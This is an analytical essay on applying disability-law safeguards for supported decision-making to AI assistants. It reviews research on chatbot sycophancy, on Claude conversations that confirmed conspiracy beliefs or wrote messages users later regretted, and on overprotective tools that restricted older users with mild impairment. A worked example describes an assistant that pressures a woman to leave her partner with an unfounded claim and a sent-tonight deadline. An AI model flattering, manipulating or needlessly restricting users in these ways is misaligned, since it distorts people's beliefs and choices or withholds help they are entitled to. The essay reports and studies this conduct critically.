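Assistants can store a great deal about their users, but this may have little to do with how close people feel to them. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot kept nothing between sessions for one group, had summaries of the earlier conversations for another, and had a profile based on a long survey for the third. All three groups felt closer to the chatbot with each session. Participants noticed the personalisation, but it made no significant difference to how close they felt or how fast the feeling grew.

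British Columbia's law treats a relationship of trust as evidence that someone can appoint a representative. This makes sense when the representative is a sister, because she has usually earned that trust by understanding the person over many years. Trust in a chatbot would be much weaker evidence if people grow close even to one that remembers nothing from the day before.

After the five days of the study by Akbulut and colleagues, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking acquaintances, friends or experts. Comfort with asking people had fallen in the group without personalisation and the group whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In the survey group, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. Every group used a chatbot, so the study can't establish that the chatbots caused the fall. If they did, it would matter for supported people,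 because their best protection against one supporter's influence is often a second person to ask.

### Loyalty and flattery

Texas requires supporters to act loyally and without self-interest. An AI assistant will never inherit property from the person it supports, but the company that provides it has a commercial interest in that person continuing to use it. The closest human parallel is a support agency that earns more when its clients need more help. Such an agency can still do good work, since clients also stay with a service that helps them.

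Developers train AI assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. This encourages sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51 per cent of online forum posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, flattering advice made people surer that they were right in a dispute and less willing to apologise or make amends. In one of these experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who talked to a flattering model rated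 themselves about 25 per cent more "in the right" than those who talked to a less flattering one, were about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship, and trusted the model more.

In another of the experiments, participants read the same replies, but some believed a person had written them. This belief made no significant difference to how much flattery changed their judgement, so a friend who always takes your side could presumably harm your judgement in the same way.

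Assistants may also flatter people more than friends do. One comparison took much of its human advice from Reddit, where people like to argue. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, in which people discussed a decision in a live text chat with either ChatGPT or another participant. ChatGPT affirmed what the person was doing in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. Both rarely challenged the person outright. But the human advisers were strangers who wrote about 65 words each, so the study doesn't show how ChatGPT compares with a sister or an old friend.

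Most definitions of undue influence would not cover this kind of flattery. It need not involve anything on the Committee's list, and it passes Wilde's test because it convinces people without overpowering them. Craigie's idea of discursive control fits better, because it depends on whether the person can respond to everything relevant about their options. In a 2025 version of their article, Cheng and colleagues report that the flattering model's responses were less likely to refer to the other person in the dispute or to that person's point of view. Luis had a similar effect in the version of the story where he left a leaflet at the bank.

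Sycophancy in these systems can be reduced. Stanford University (2026) reports that the same researchers could do this by modifying a model, and that even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical.

### Dismissal, liability and scale

An AI assistant is easier to stop relying on than many relatives are, except for users who have come to feel that they can't manage without it. A user can stop without hurting anyone's feelings or losing their home, while a man whose only supporter is the sister he lives with risks both if he turns down her help.

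An AI assistant is much less accountable than a human supporter. If Ana's supporter Luis cheats her, she can sue him, her family can confront him, and he may go to prison. An assistant has no money or reputation of its own to lose, so Ana would have to bring any claim against the company that provides it. Courts and regulators can hold the company to account, but they are unlikely to examine what its product told Ana in a particular conversation. Nobody who knows her will see that conversation either, unless she shows it to them.

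However, she could show it to them, because the conversation exists in writing. The judges in *Re T* had no record of what the mother said. A record helps only if somebody reads it, and many people would hate to have their conversations read, but few human supporters leave a record.

A widely used assistant also advises many people at once. Luis's dislike of monthly fees affects one bank account, but a similar bias in a popular assistant could move thousands of customers away from banks with branches, and none of them would notice a pattern. The bias might be easier to correct in an assistant than in thousands of human supporters, though, because a developer only has to change one model.

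### What an assistant offers that relatives may not

An AI assistant is available at any hour and costs little or nothing, so it could help people who have nobody else to ask, such as the isolated older people in British Columbia.

The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research on personal financial advice, which many people cannot afford. The researchers found that AI models generally gave good long-term advice, but that its quality varied substantially with how users worded their questions. This disadvantages people who need support, since someone who finds a pension plan hard to understand will probably also find it hard to ask a precise question about one. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports that following the advice would bring people closer to the saving and spending that standard economic models recommend. This suggests that the advice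 is prudent, but it judges the advice by a general view of what is good for people, which is closer to a best-interests test than to the Committee's standard of will and preferences.

An assistant also has no family stake in the outcome. It would not have worried about a daughter in Bali or feared the coroner's court, although its developer may have its own legal reasons for making it cautious.

An AI assistant's most useful quality may be its patience. *Interacting with Alexa* (Senette, 2026) describes an Italian woman with Down syndrome who used Amazon's voice assistant at home for nine months. She had given up on a tablet because the menus and icons frustrated her, but she could ask Alexa for music by speaking. The device also reminded her to take medication, put on her glasses before going out and do other everyday tasks. She completed the task after 1,280 of 1,350 reminders, including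 all 270 about medication. Before that, when her caregiver did most of the reminding, she took her medication about half the time, by the study's estimate.

These figures come from one person, and the earlier one is only an estimate. They also measure compliance rather than autonomy. If someone followed a human supporter's suggestions 95 per cent of the time, that might cause concern. Whether Alexa's reminders supported her autonomy depends on who chose them and whether she felt free to ignore them. For medication she had agreed to take, the reminders were probably a great help.

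The woman called the device "my Alexa", wished it goodnight and worried that relatives who used it might change its behaviour. She had to adapt to it, too. The word "notification" was not part of her everyday vocabulary, so commands that required it often failed. When she asked why a programme was missing from the television listings Alexa had just given her, it could not connect this question to her earlier one. Newer assistants based on large language models (AI systems trained on vast amounts of text) can usually follow such a conversation, though Senette notes that there is still little evidence on how accessible they are to people with Down syndrome.

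Another barrier is that speech interfaces often require clear articulation and precise requests, as Naraghi, Nierling and Wölfel point out in *Enabling Dilemma of AI for Disabled Individuals*. *Technologies to Support Self-determination for People with Intellectual Disability and ASD* (2025) concludes that digital tools in general are far from suiting every form of disability. One reason is that AI systems, as a disabled robotics researcher notes in Thisability's *Disability community has long wrestled with ‘helpful’ technologies* (2025), learn common patterns from large datasets in which unusual bodies, voices and ways of thinking are rare. A mother who has listened to her son for thirty years has an advantage here because she has learned from him alone.

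### Sentences from a few words

Some people who cannot speak use a communication aid, a device that says aloud the words or symbols they select. This is slow, but a language model can speed it up by expanding a few words into a full sentence. Suppose a man selects "sister", "Sunday" and "no". The aid might offer "I don't want to see my sister on Sunday", "My sister isn't coming on Sunday" or "I can't make Sunday, but give my sister my love". He picks one, and the device speaks it.

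If he can understand all three options and reject them, he is in much the same position as a minister who approves a civil servant's draft. The time he saves may let him join a conversation that would otherwise have moved on. But if he is tired or cannot easily read the options, he may accept a sentence that is only roughly right. His listener will then hear a fluent remark about love that came from the model, whereas three bare words would at least have prompted the listener to ask what he meant.

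With facilitated communication, observers had to run experiments to find out who was writing. A communication aid can record which words the man selected and which the model added, and could show both to the listener. The listener would then know who chose each word, but not whether the finished sentence expressed what he wanted to say.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted the opinions people expressed in their texts. This problem is milder for people who can write without help. Someone who depends on the model for every full sentence has fewer chances to notice such a shift and fewer ways to complain about it.

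*Mind, machine, and the law*, which applies the CRPD to neurotechnology, argues that assistive technologies should enhance a person's decision-making, not replace it, and that people must keep the right to decide whether and how to use them. On that view, a care home should not switch on sentence expansion for the man just because it makes conversations quicker for the staff, since he may prefer his three words.

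### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Nobody knows how often human supporters steer the people they support, but there are some figures for one AI assistant. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with its assistant, Claude, in one week of December 2025.

On one account, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest might wrongly come to believe that the site is scrubland. They might know it is a forest but yield to pressure to put economic needs first, even though they care more about the trees. Or they might know their own view but send an AI-written comment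 that expresses a different one.

Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what a person really values or what they did next, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for these three kinds of disempowerment. A smaller model filtered out irrelevant conversations, then a version of Claude rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the rates of severe cases.

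| Potential for | What could happen | Severe cases | Most common mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user forms false beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations | Flattering confirmation of what the user already thinks |
| Value judgement distortion | The user hands over moral judgements | 1 in 2,100 | Verdicts on someone's character |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values | 1 in 6,000 | Complete scripts, such as messages ready to send |

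Mild cases of each kind were far more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. The potential was also higher when users were vulnerable, attached to the assistant, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority. About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

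In the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them. In others, it labelled partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave. Some people asked Claude to word every romantic message and sent what it wrote. Claude's behaviour here is closer to that of a supporter who never asks what the person thinks than to that of a controlling carer who discourages independence, because users mostly asked for these answers and seldom objected to them.

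The study also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief. It found them for reality distortion in 0.048 per cent of conversations and for action distortion in 0.018 per cent, but found none for value judgement distortion in the sample. Some users who had sent AI-written messages said "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their own intuition.

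### Approval and regret

To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues analysed a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment had above-average approval. Approval was below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. But it stayed above average where they had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

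This is a problem for any safeguard that relies on the person to object. McCarthy and Howard count a decision as endorsed partly because nobody can interpret the person as contesting it, but a user whose false beliefs an assistant has confirmed won't contest a decision based on them. It is also a problem for developers, because training on approval could reward answers that people later regret.

Sharma and colleagues tested that possibility with a preference model, which scores an assistant's answers during training according to what people are likely to prefer. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, then used the model to select the highest-scoring one for each prompt. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as the answers in general, so the model did not strongly favour such answers but did little to discourage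 them.

The automatic grader in this test sometimes treated identical advice differently depending on whether the answer added a phrase like "but you know best". Human supporters also say this, and it doesn't always mean much.

### What the rates can and cannot establish

An interaction can have disempowerment potential without causing harm. Sharma and colleagues say that a doctor's consultation has this potential because the doctor controls both the treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. Whether it disempowers the patient depends on what the doctor does. By the same reasoning, most good support for people with intellectual disabilities would have some disempowerment potential, and the mother who overruled her daughter about the pacemaker would surely score highly. Nobody has rated human supporters on this scale, so the figures can't show whether Claude is better or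 worse than they are.

The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because a user who regrets a message may never return to say so. The study looked at conversations one at a time, so it also misses any dependence that builds up over months. The ratings are rough: more than 95 per cent were within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale one level separates "moderate" from "severe", and severe cases are so rare that small errors matter. The results also cover only one company's assistant. Among the conversations that users rated, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the assistant, its users or the kind of user who leaves ratings had changed.

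Sharma and colleagues judge deference by whether it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or actions that don't fit the person's values. They hold that it is not in itself harmful or a sign of disempowerment, since children defer to parents and adults sometimes choose to let others take charge. They also hold that losing a skill need not be disempowering, as with people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. This is very close to the view that Jack can remain autonomous while needing more help each year.

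They also face Szmukler's difficulty. They use "values" to mean deep guiding principles rather than passing preferences, much as he separates will from preference, and someone still has to judge which is which. A supporter who has known the person for years may get this wrong, and a model that has read one conversation has far less to go on.

### Whether people act on the advice

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had sought personal advice said they had followed it. The rate was 77.7 per cent when the model had personal information about the user and 73.6 per cent when it did not. In the control group, 59.5 per cent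 said they had followed whatever advice had come up, which suggests that much of the advice was easy to follow. But over those weeks, advice on personal problems did no more for people's well-being than chatting about hobbies.

In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants decided how much real money to give to a malaria charity if they won a £97 lottery prize. They rated ChatGPT as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences were not statistically significant.

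These results are compatible if people often seek advice on decisions they have largely made already. What participants planned to give before the conversation strongly predicted what they gave afterwards. ChatGPT also adapted to them. When the researchers asked it to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, but the amounts it suggested to participants averaged about £37. A human supporter who set aside their own view in this way would be following Scope's guidance on neutrality. However, ChatGPT's adaptation could equally be the flattery that Cheng and colleagues warn about, and the amounts alone can't distinguish the two.

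Advice from an assistant can also affect how people deal with other advisers. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment that gave randomly selected patients access to a chatbot. Those patients reported being less satisfied with their consultations and communicating less smoothly with their doctors, and they were less inclined to follow medical advice, though several of these estimates were imprecise. These effects may be harmful, or they may result from patients arriving with better questions. Saks's friends might affect her dealings with her doctors in the same way.

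Few of these experiments provide much evidence about people who need a supporter to understand a bank's terms. They may be more easily swayed than other people by a confident answer, or they may benefit more from a clear one.

### Whether the model applies to users in general

One could object that the comparison is misplaced. Supported decision-making is an alternative to guardianship, and a lawyer who asks an assistant to plan a holiday has never been at risk of being placed under guardianship. Treating the two alike could also weaken disabled people's claim to support. If access to a chatbot counts as support, a government might conclude that it has met its duty under Article 12 by giving disabled people an app.

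The case for supported decision-making began from the observation that everyone decides with help, so it doesn't depend on a special kind of autonomy for disabled people. The robotics researcher in the Thisability article adds that disabled people have had to think more explicitly than most about what it means to need help to live. They have long experience of helpers who don't listen, and some have put spikes on their wheelchair handles to stop strangers pushing them without asking. People who use an AI assistant that acts before asking could learn from that experience.

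Both sides are right about different parts of the model. The legal part does not apply to the lawyer, who has no claim on the state for help with a holiday and needs no protection from court-appointed guardianship. The account of what makes a decision someone's own still applies, because it depends on how the help works and not on a diagnosis. If hiding an option from Ana undermines her choice of bank account, hiding one from the lawyer undermines the choice of hotel, although the lawyer can more easily find out and has less to lose.

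That difference in what people can check also limits how far general findings apply to disabled users. Naraghi and colleagues warn that even if AI gives disabled people more control over their own lives, they may end up worse off relative to everyone else if other people gain more. If a bank closed the branch near the laundry because most customers now used assistants, Ana could be worse off even if her own assistant worked well, because she wanted a person to talk to.

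## What the safeguards suggest for AI assistants

The delegates who drafted Article 12(4) had courts, guardians and human supporters in mind, and the duties they wrote fall on states. The safeguards would arguably apply directly if a public service gave Ana an AI assistant in place of a supporter, but they do not bind a company whose assistant she downloads herself. The same problems arise in that case, though, and most of the safeguards have some counterpart in how an assistant could work.

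Neither the CRPD nor General Comment No. 1 mentions AI, so the verdicts in this table are inferences from the rules for human supporters.

| Safeguard | Does it carry over? | What a model can do in conversation | What a provider or regulator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice and easy exit | With changes | Encourage the user's other relationships | Let users move and delete their data, and give notice before withdrawing a service |
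| Limits on acting without the person | Almost as it stands | Show the exact action and ask | Build permissions that the model cannot override |
| Freedom from conflicts of interest | Fails as an absolute rule, but works as a duty of loyalty | Disclose a known interest | Stop rewarding use that does the user no good |
| Protection against undue influence | With changes | Keep the discussion open | Test for pressure and flattery |
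| Independent advice | Only as a recommendation | Suggest someone suitable to ask | Make human advice available and affordable |
| Challenge by third parties | Fails for single conversations | Very little | Accept complaints about the product |
| Regular review | With changes | Ask whether the help still suits the user | Review the assistant, not the user |
| Proportionality | As it stands | Match its caution to the stakes | Let users adjust the restrictions |

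A model can affect only the conversation it is in, not what its developer rewards in training, who may read the transcript or when the company retires it.

### Leaving an assistant

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires that people be able to refuse support, and to change or end it at any time. Leaving an AI assistant is easier than dismissing a relative who provides support, but it gets harder as the assistant stores more information about the user. Someone who has spent two years explaining their health, debts and family to one assistant would have to start again with another. Providers could make switching easier by letting users export this information in a format that other assistants can read.

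A right to leave means little to someone who feels unable to. Sharma and colleagues found users who asked Claude whether to shower or eat first, and who were distressed about message limits or losing a conversation. In about a quarter of the conversations that showed moderate or severe dependence, the user had lost other support because relatives and friends were absent or estranged, or because the user had rejected them. Like the man whose only supporter is the sister he lives with, these users are formally free to leave but would find it hard to do so.

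The objection is sound. People need somebody else to turn to before they can use the right. An assistant can help a little, for instance by helping a user write to an old friend. The larger duty falls on governments, which the Committee already expects to create support for isolated people. Dependence also gives providers a reason to give plenty of notice before they withdraw an assistant or change how it behaves, since the people who rely on it most would suffer most from losing it overnight.

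### Acting only with permission

In Texas, a supporter may not make decisions for the person they support. This rule is easier to enforce against an assistant than against a relative. It is hard to stop Luis from picking up Ana's phone, but a provider can block an assistant from sending a message or payment until she approves it. The software should enforce that limit rather than leave it to the model's judgment, because a model that has misread what Ana wants may also misjudge whether it needs to ask her.

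If an assistant asked its user about everything, she would soon approve requests without reading them. It would be sensible to let her give standing permission for routine tasks she can undo, and to require fresh approval for anything that costs a lot, commits her to other people or cannot be undone. Standing permissions should also expire, or an assistant could go on blocking a friend because of something she once said in anger.

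User approval is a limited safeguard. The users who regretted sending messages written by Claude had chosen to send them, so asking them to confirm might not have stopped them. An assistant could reduce this risk by first asking what the user wants the other person to understand, then drafting the message from the answer.

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) gives some support for this approach. It is about AI agents that act as proxies in advance care planning, in which people decide what medical care they would want if they became unable to say. Participants resisted plain yes-or-no recommendations and preferred a conversational, reflective style, which helped them think about the decisions and prepare for difficult talks with other people. The paper proposes that such tools should let people give different weight to different considerations. That would make the agent more useful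 before a decision, but it would not justify letting the agent make the decision.

### Loyalty instead of neutrality about money

Article 12(4) requires measures to be free of conflict of interest. Taken literally, this would rule out any assistant whose provider earns more when people use it more. British Columbia faced a similar problem with relatives who stand to inherit, and chose to tolerate the conflict. The Texan duty of loyalty seems a better guide because it allows supporters to have interests of their own but restricts how they act on them. A provider under such a duty could charge a subscription, but could not train its assistant to prolong conversations that don't help the user, or to recommend a bank because the bank had paid the provider.

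Disclosure would help with the bank, but it would do less about an undetected bias from training, which only the developer can address. Sharma and colleagues propose that developers train models on users' long-term outcomes as well as their immediate satisfaction. They also want standard comparisons of the values that different models express, so that people can make an informed choice between them. The legal duty of loyalty, by contrast, is an inference from the Texas statute.

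Long-term outcomes are hard to measure. A developer could ask people months later whether they were glad they followed an assistant's advice, but people who had come to believe something false might still say yes.

### A conversation about leaving a partner

Nadia has no disability and has lived with Tom for six years. Late one night, after an argument, she tells an assistant that Tom spent their holiday savings on a motorbike without asking her, and she asks whether she should leave him. The assistant calls Tom financially manipulative and says that he is probably hiding other debts, that she deserves better and that she should go. When she objects that he nursed her mother through her last illness, it answers that manipulative people are often kind when it suits them. She asks for a message to send him. The assistant writes one and advises her to send it that night, before she loses her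 nerve, and she does.

Nadia is invented, but Sharma and colleagues describe similar replies from Claude, which gave some users instructions about when to send messages it had drafted and answered questions such as "does he love me". Users most often risked forming false beliefs about what other people were thinking.

English courts developed most of the tests of undue influence for people, so applying them to an assistant takes some guesswork.

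The problem with this conversation is clearest under the discursive control model. The assistant could reasonably give a verdict because Nadia asked for one, and Craigie has doubts about "If I were you..." only when nobody has invited the advice. The trouble started when Nadia defended Tom by pointing to his care for her mother. This was a fact about the relationship from before the conversation, and the assistant turned it into more evidence against him, which left her with nothing she could say in his favour. The assistant then created a deadline by advising her to send the message that night.

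The Committee's definition probably covers it too, on narrower grounds. The assistant had no basis for suggesting that Tom had other debts, and its remark about Nadia losing her nerve looks like manipulation. The definition refers to signs of deception or manipulation in the interaction and does not mention intent, so it can be applied even though it is unclear whether an assistant can intend to deceive. Without those two remarks, however, little in the conversation would meet the definition, even though Nadia would still have heard only the case for leaving.

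On the overborne will model, the answer depends on Nadia's state of mind. She was tired and upset, which Lord Donaldson thought makes people less able to resist pressure. But the assistant seems to have convinced her, which Wilde's test allows. If she said the next morning that the message wasn't really hers, that would be some evidence that the assistant had overpowered her instead, but not conclusive evidence, since people also regret decisions that were entirely their own.

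A court inferring influence from the situation would probably find nothing in Nadia's decision that needed explaining, because couples often separate over money and the assistant gained nothing. The result might change if the app sold companionship, because its provider would then profit from Nadia being alone. It might also change if she had told the same assistant a week earlier that she hoped to marry Tom, provided the court compared her decision with her history.

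The incapacity model doesn't apply to Nadia, because the Mental Capacity Act requires an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. If she had a learning disability, a judge might find that the pressure had left her unable to weigh the decision. She could then lose the power to decide where to live because an assistant had behaved badly.

The conversation is also unlikely to raise concern under the vulnerability model, unless she was in some kind of crisis. Craigie discusses *Re L*, a case about an elderly couple and their controlling son, in which the Court of Appeal noted that "very little pressure" may be enough when it plays on affection or duty. But while a judge can order a son to keep away from his parents, it is hard to see what order would protect a woman from an app.

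Craigie worries that discursive control might make supported decisions too easy to void. That matters much less here, because the test would govern how the assistant behaves, not whether Nadia's break-up is valid. Applying the test too broadly would make the assistant too cautious to give an opinion.

The assistant could have given its opinion and still left her room to think. It could have pointed out that it had heard only one side, asked whether Tom had done anything like this before, and acknowledged that his kindness to her mother mattered. It could have written the message she wanted and offered a second one asking Tom to talk. It could also have suggested that she read both again in the morning, which would have been little trouble for her.

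That last suggestion would be bad advice if Tom were violent, so the assistant should find out whether she is safe before it recommends waiting. Sharma and colleagues similarly think that immediate safety should come before empowerment in acute crises.

### Bans in the EU and developers' own rules

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation by AI since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

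Article 5(1)(a) bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if several other conditions are also met, according to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. The techniques must aim to distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and the result must be significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it.

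The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the ban applies even when no one intends to manipulate. The Commission notes that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or from training on human feedback, without anyone wanting it to.

Nadia could argue that she would not otherwise have sent the message, but a complaint would probably fail. A break-up may not count as significant harm. The Commission also makes an exception for incidental manipulative behaviour if the provider has taken suitable precautions. And it reads the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. "Lawful persuasion" remains legal. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, this covers systems that work transparently, facilitate free and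 informed consent and comply with other laws.

The ban is therefore somewhat like the Committee's definition of undue influence with a requirement of serious harm added. This is reasonable for a rule with such large fines, but an assistant could put a lot of pressure on people without breaking it, especially if it pushed them towards prudent choices. The Commission's explanation of an informed decision is more demanding, because it includes understanding the available options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may be affecting one's own behaviour. An assistant that met this standard would nearly satisfy the discursive control test.

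Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, where this distorts their behaviour and causes significant harm. EPR, a European network of disability services, quotes the Commission's aim of protecting disabled people from "harmful undue influence, manipulation, and exploitation". Craigie distrusts tests based on vulnerability because judges could use them to set aside disabled people's decisions. The EU's ban carries less of this risk because it restricts the provider and does not limit the person's legal capacity. But a cautious provider might fear a fine and give disabled users a more limited assistant than everyone else gets.

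Developers have also published their own rules. Sharma and colleagues note that companies now train models partly on material generated from such documents, and cite OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The January 2026 version of the constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, while someone who depends on Claude for emotional support should have other sources of support too. The October 2025 Model Spec directs OpenAI's models to respect users' relationships with other people and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance.

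The constitution's test is similar to the Committee's view that support should build skills only if the person wishes. It has the same weakness, because years of help can shape what a person would endorse. A company can also rewrite its constitution at any time, and a model may not follow it. Nadia's assistant could have broken both sets of rules without giving her any obvious legal claim.

### When to suggest another adviser

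If a transaction calls for an explanation, an English court will usually want to know whether the person had independent advice. An assistant can suggest that the user talk to someone they trust, but users would soon stop noticing if it did so in every answer. The suggestion is more useful when a decision is hard to reverse, contradicts what the user has said before and has been kept secret from everyone else. Most risk-taking would not meet all three conditions. For example, a woman who has gambled on new businesses all her life would not meet them by starting another.

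They require the assistant to remember what she has said, so someone who turns off its memory for privacy would lose some of this protection.

Nadia may also struggle to get an independent second opinion from another AI assistant. Flattery is common among the leading models, so a rival company's assistant could easily flatter her too. Starting a new conversation with the same assistant would be even worse, although asking it to argue Tom's side might help. A friend who knows both her and Tom would be better, or a relationship counsellor if she can afford one.

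The safeguard would also lose its legal force. A bank that lets a wife guarantee her husband's debts without independent advice may lose its security, but a court cannot undo a break-up because nobody took advice first. Few people would accept a law that made them consult a solicitor before ending a relationship.

### Challenges, reviews and privacy

The Committee wants third parties to be able to challenge a supporter who is not following the person's will and preferences. In Nadia's case, Tom is the third party with the strongest reason to object. Letting him read the conversation would be a serious violation of her privacy, and it would be dangerous if he were violent. A general right for relatives to inspect a person's conversations would be most useful to those who want to control that person. This safeguard therefore doesn't work for AI assistants unless the user chooses to show someone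 the conversation.

It works better for complaints about the product. Under the AI Act, anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the bans may complain to a national authority, even if the system has not affected them. A friend of Nadia's could therefore complain, though one conversation would not show how the assistant usually behaves.

Regular review could supply the missing evidence. For human support, Article 12(4) requires an independent authority or court to review the measure that applies to a particular person. Doing this for each user of an AI assistant would require officials to read millions of private conversations. It would make more sense to review the assistant itself and repeat the review whenever the provider changes it.

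Sharma and colleagues demonstrated one method using their tool, Clio, which groups and summarises similar conversations so that researchers can see patterns without reading what people wrote. Patterns matter because rare failures add up. The researchers calculate that, at the rate they found, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

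Some people will object that this is still surveillance, because a machine reads the conversations even if no person does. They have a point, since the Committee says that supporters must fully respect people's privacy, and it criticises substitute decision-making partly for giving the decision-maker so much personal information. Testing an assistant with invented conversations avoids this intrusion, and a regulator can do it without the company's data, but testers find only the problems they think to look for. A fair compromise might be to test routinely and to analyse real conversations only occasionally, in aggregate, with limits on how long anyone keeps the data.

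The review should also be independent, which the Claude study was not, since its lead author worked at Anthropic. The researchers have published their prompts and rating scales, so outsiders could use the same method on other assistants if companies gave them access. They would need to check the results, because the summaries did not always match the conversations.

The researchers also propose that assistants check in with users from time to time, as people do in relationships. An assistant could ask Nadia every few months whether she is happy with how much she relies on it. She might not answer candidly, since an assistant asking about itself is like a supporter sitting in on an interview about their own help. The provider could instead ask her outside her conversations with the assistant, and keep her answer from it.

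### Protections for people with cognitive impairment

The principle of proportionality needs no change for AI, but it is hard to apply because a general-purpose assistant rarely has much information about its user.

The designers of some products do know. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied AI tools that older people with cognitive impairment used for health questions, memory training, health management or companionship. The interviews covered 45 people aged 60 or over, of whom 22 had mild impairment, 12 moderate and 11 severe. The researchers spoke to 31 directly and relied on doctors or relatives for the other 14. They identified five ways the tools supported or protected people, and users complained about all five.

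| Mechanism | Example | Difficulty for some users |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting what the AI says | When a man asked about dizziness, it listed possible causes and referred him to a doctor | Another man wanted only a general idea and kept getting the same referral |
| Involving other people | A man could not change the time of a reminder without a second person's face | Users felt they needed approval for things they could decide themselves |
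| Keeping the user thinking | It helped a man find his medicine by asking which drawers he had opened | The questions continued when people were tired |
| Limiting the relationship | It paused long chats and suggested doing something else | Some users found it more convenient than talking to people and wanted to continue |
| Explaining and controlling risks | It warned users that it was recording them | One man did not understand the warning, and another no longer dared to say everything |

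Only the questions about drawers helped anyone think. The other mechanisms reduced risk by restricting the tool or the person using it. Almost all participants with mild impairment, and many with moderate impairment, described tensions between protection and autonomy. One woman said tasks she could have done alone now took many steps and involved other people. The man who needed a second face for his reminder wanted to chat with AI "like a normal person" and said this kind of care suffocated him.

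A man with moderate impairment, by contrast, said the limited answers were now "just right for me". He said he would once have been angry at getting so little information, but he could feel himself slowing down.

Meng and colleagues conclude that the protective mechanisms can give people with severe impairment safeguards they need, but restrict people with mild impairment. The evidence for the restriction is stronger because it comes from the people who experienced it. All 11 people with severe impairment were represented in the study only by their carers, so the evidence that protection helped them is mostly the opinion of doctors and relatives. One carer said of a woman, "She just does whatever she's told", and saw no sign that she minded, but the woman may have stopped objecting without being content.

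The researchers point out that people with more severe impairment used the tools less and expected less from them, and that carers often chose the options and told the person what to press. If evaluators ask only the carers, a tool could get better reviews the more it excludes the user from decisions.

The study relies on people's memories of a particular set of health products, at one point in time, and doctors selected the participants. It can't show how common these complaints are among people who use general-purpose assistants.

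### Caution that turns into paternalism

Assistants could also be overprotective of people without any impairment. If developers responded to cases like Nadia's by having assistants decline to discuss relationships, she could ring a friend instead, but somebody with no friend to ring would have less help. Nadia is an adult who asked a direct question, and refusing to answer it would be a poor way to respect her autonomy.

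Meng and colleagues propose that tools for people with cognitive impairment should adjust their protections as people's needs change. They suggest tracking those needs through doctors' assessments and signs such as slow responses, confusion and expressions of frustration. A man with mild impairment might then not need a relative's face scan to change a reminder. But the software would also be continually assessing his mental capacity, and might take options away because he responded slowly one afternoon. He could at least argue with a professional, but the Committee objects to making support depend on assessments of mental capacity even when professionals carry them out.

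Their other proposal fits Article 12 better. Users could say how involved they want carers to be and which decisions they regard as their own, and the tool would explain why a restriction had taken effect.

Ireland's tiers of support suggest a further rule, that protection could depend on what the assistant has the power to do, regardless of the user's diagnosis. This is an inference from the Irish law, and the researchers don't propose it. For any user, an assistant that explains a letter needs few restrictions, but one that can move savings should wait for confirmation.

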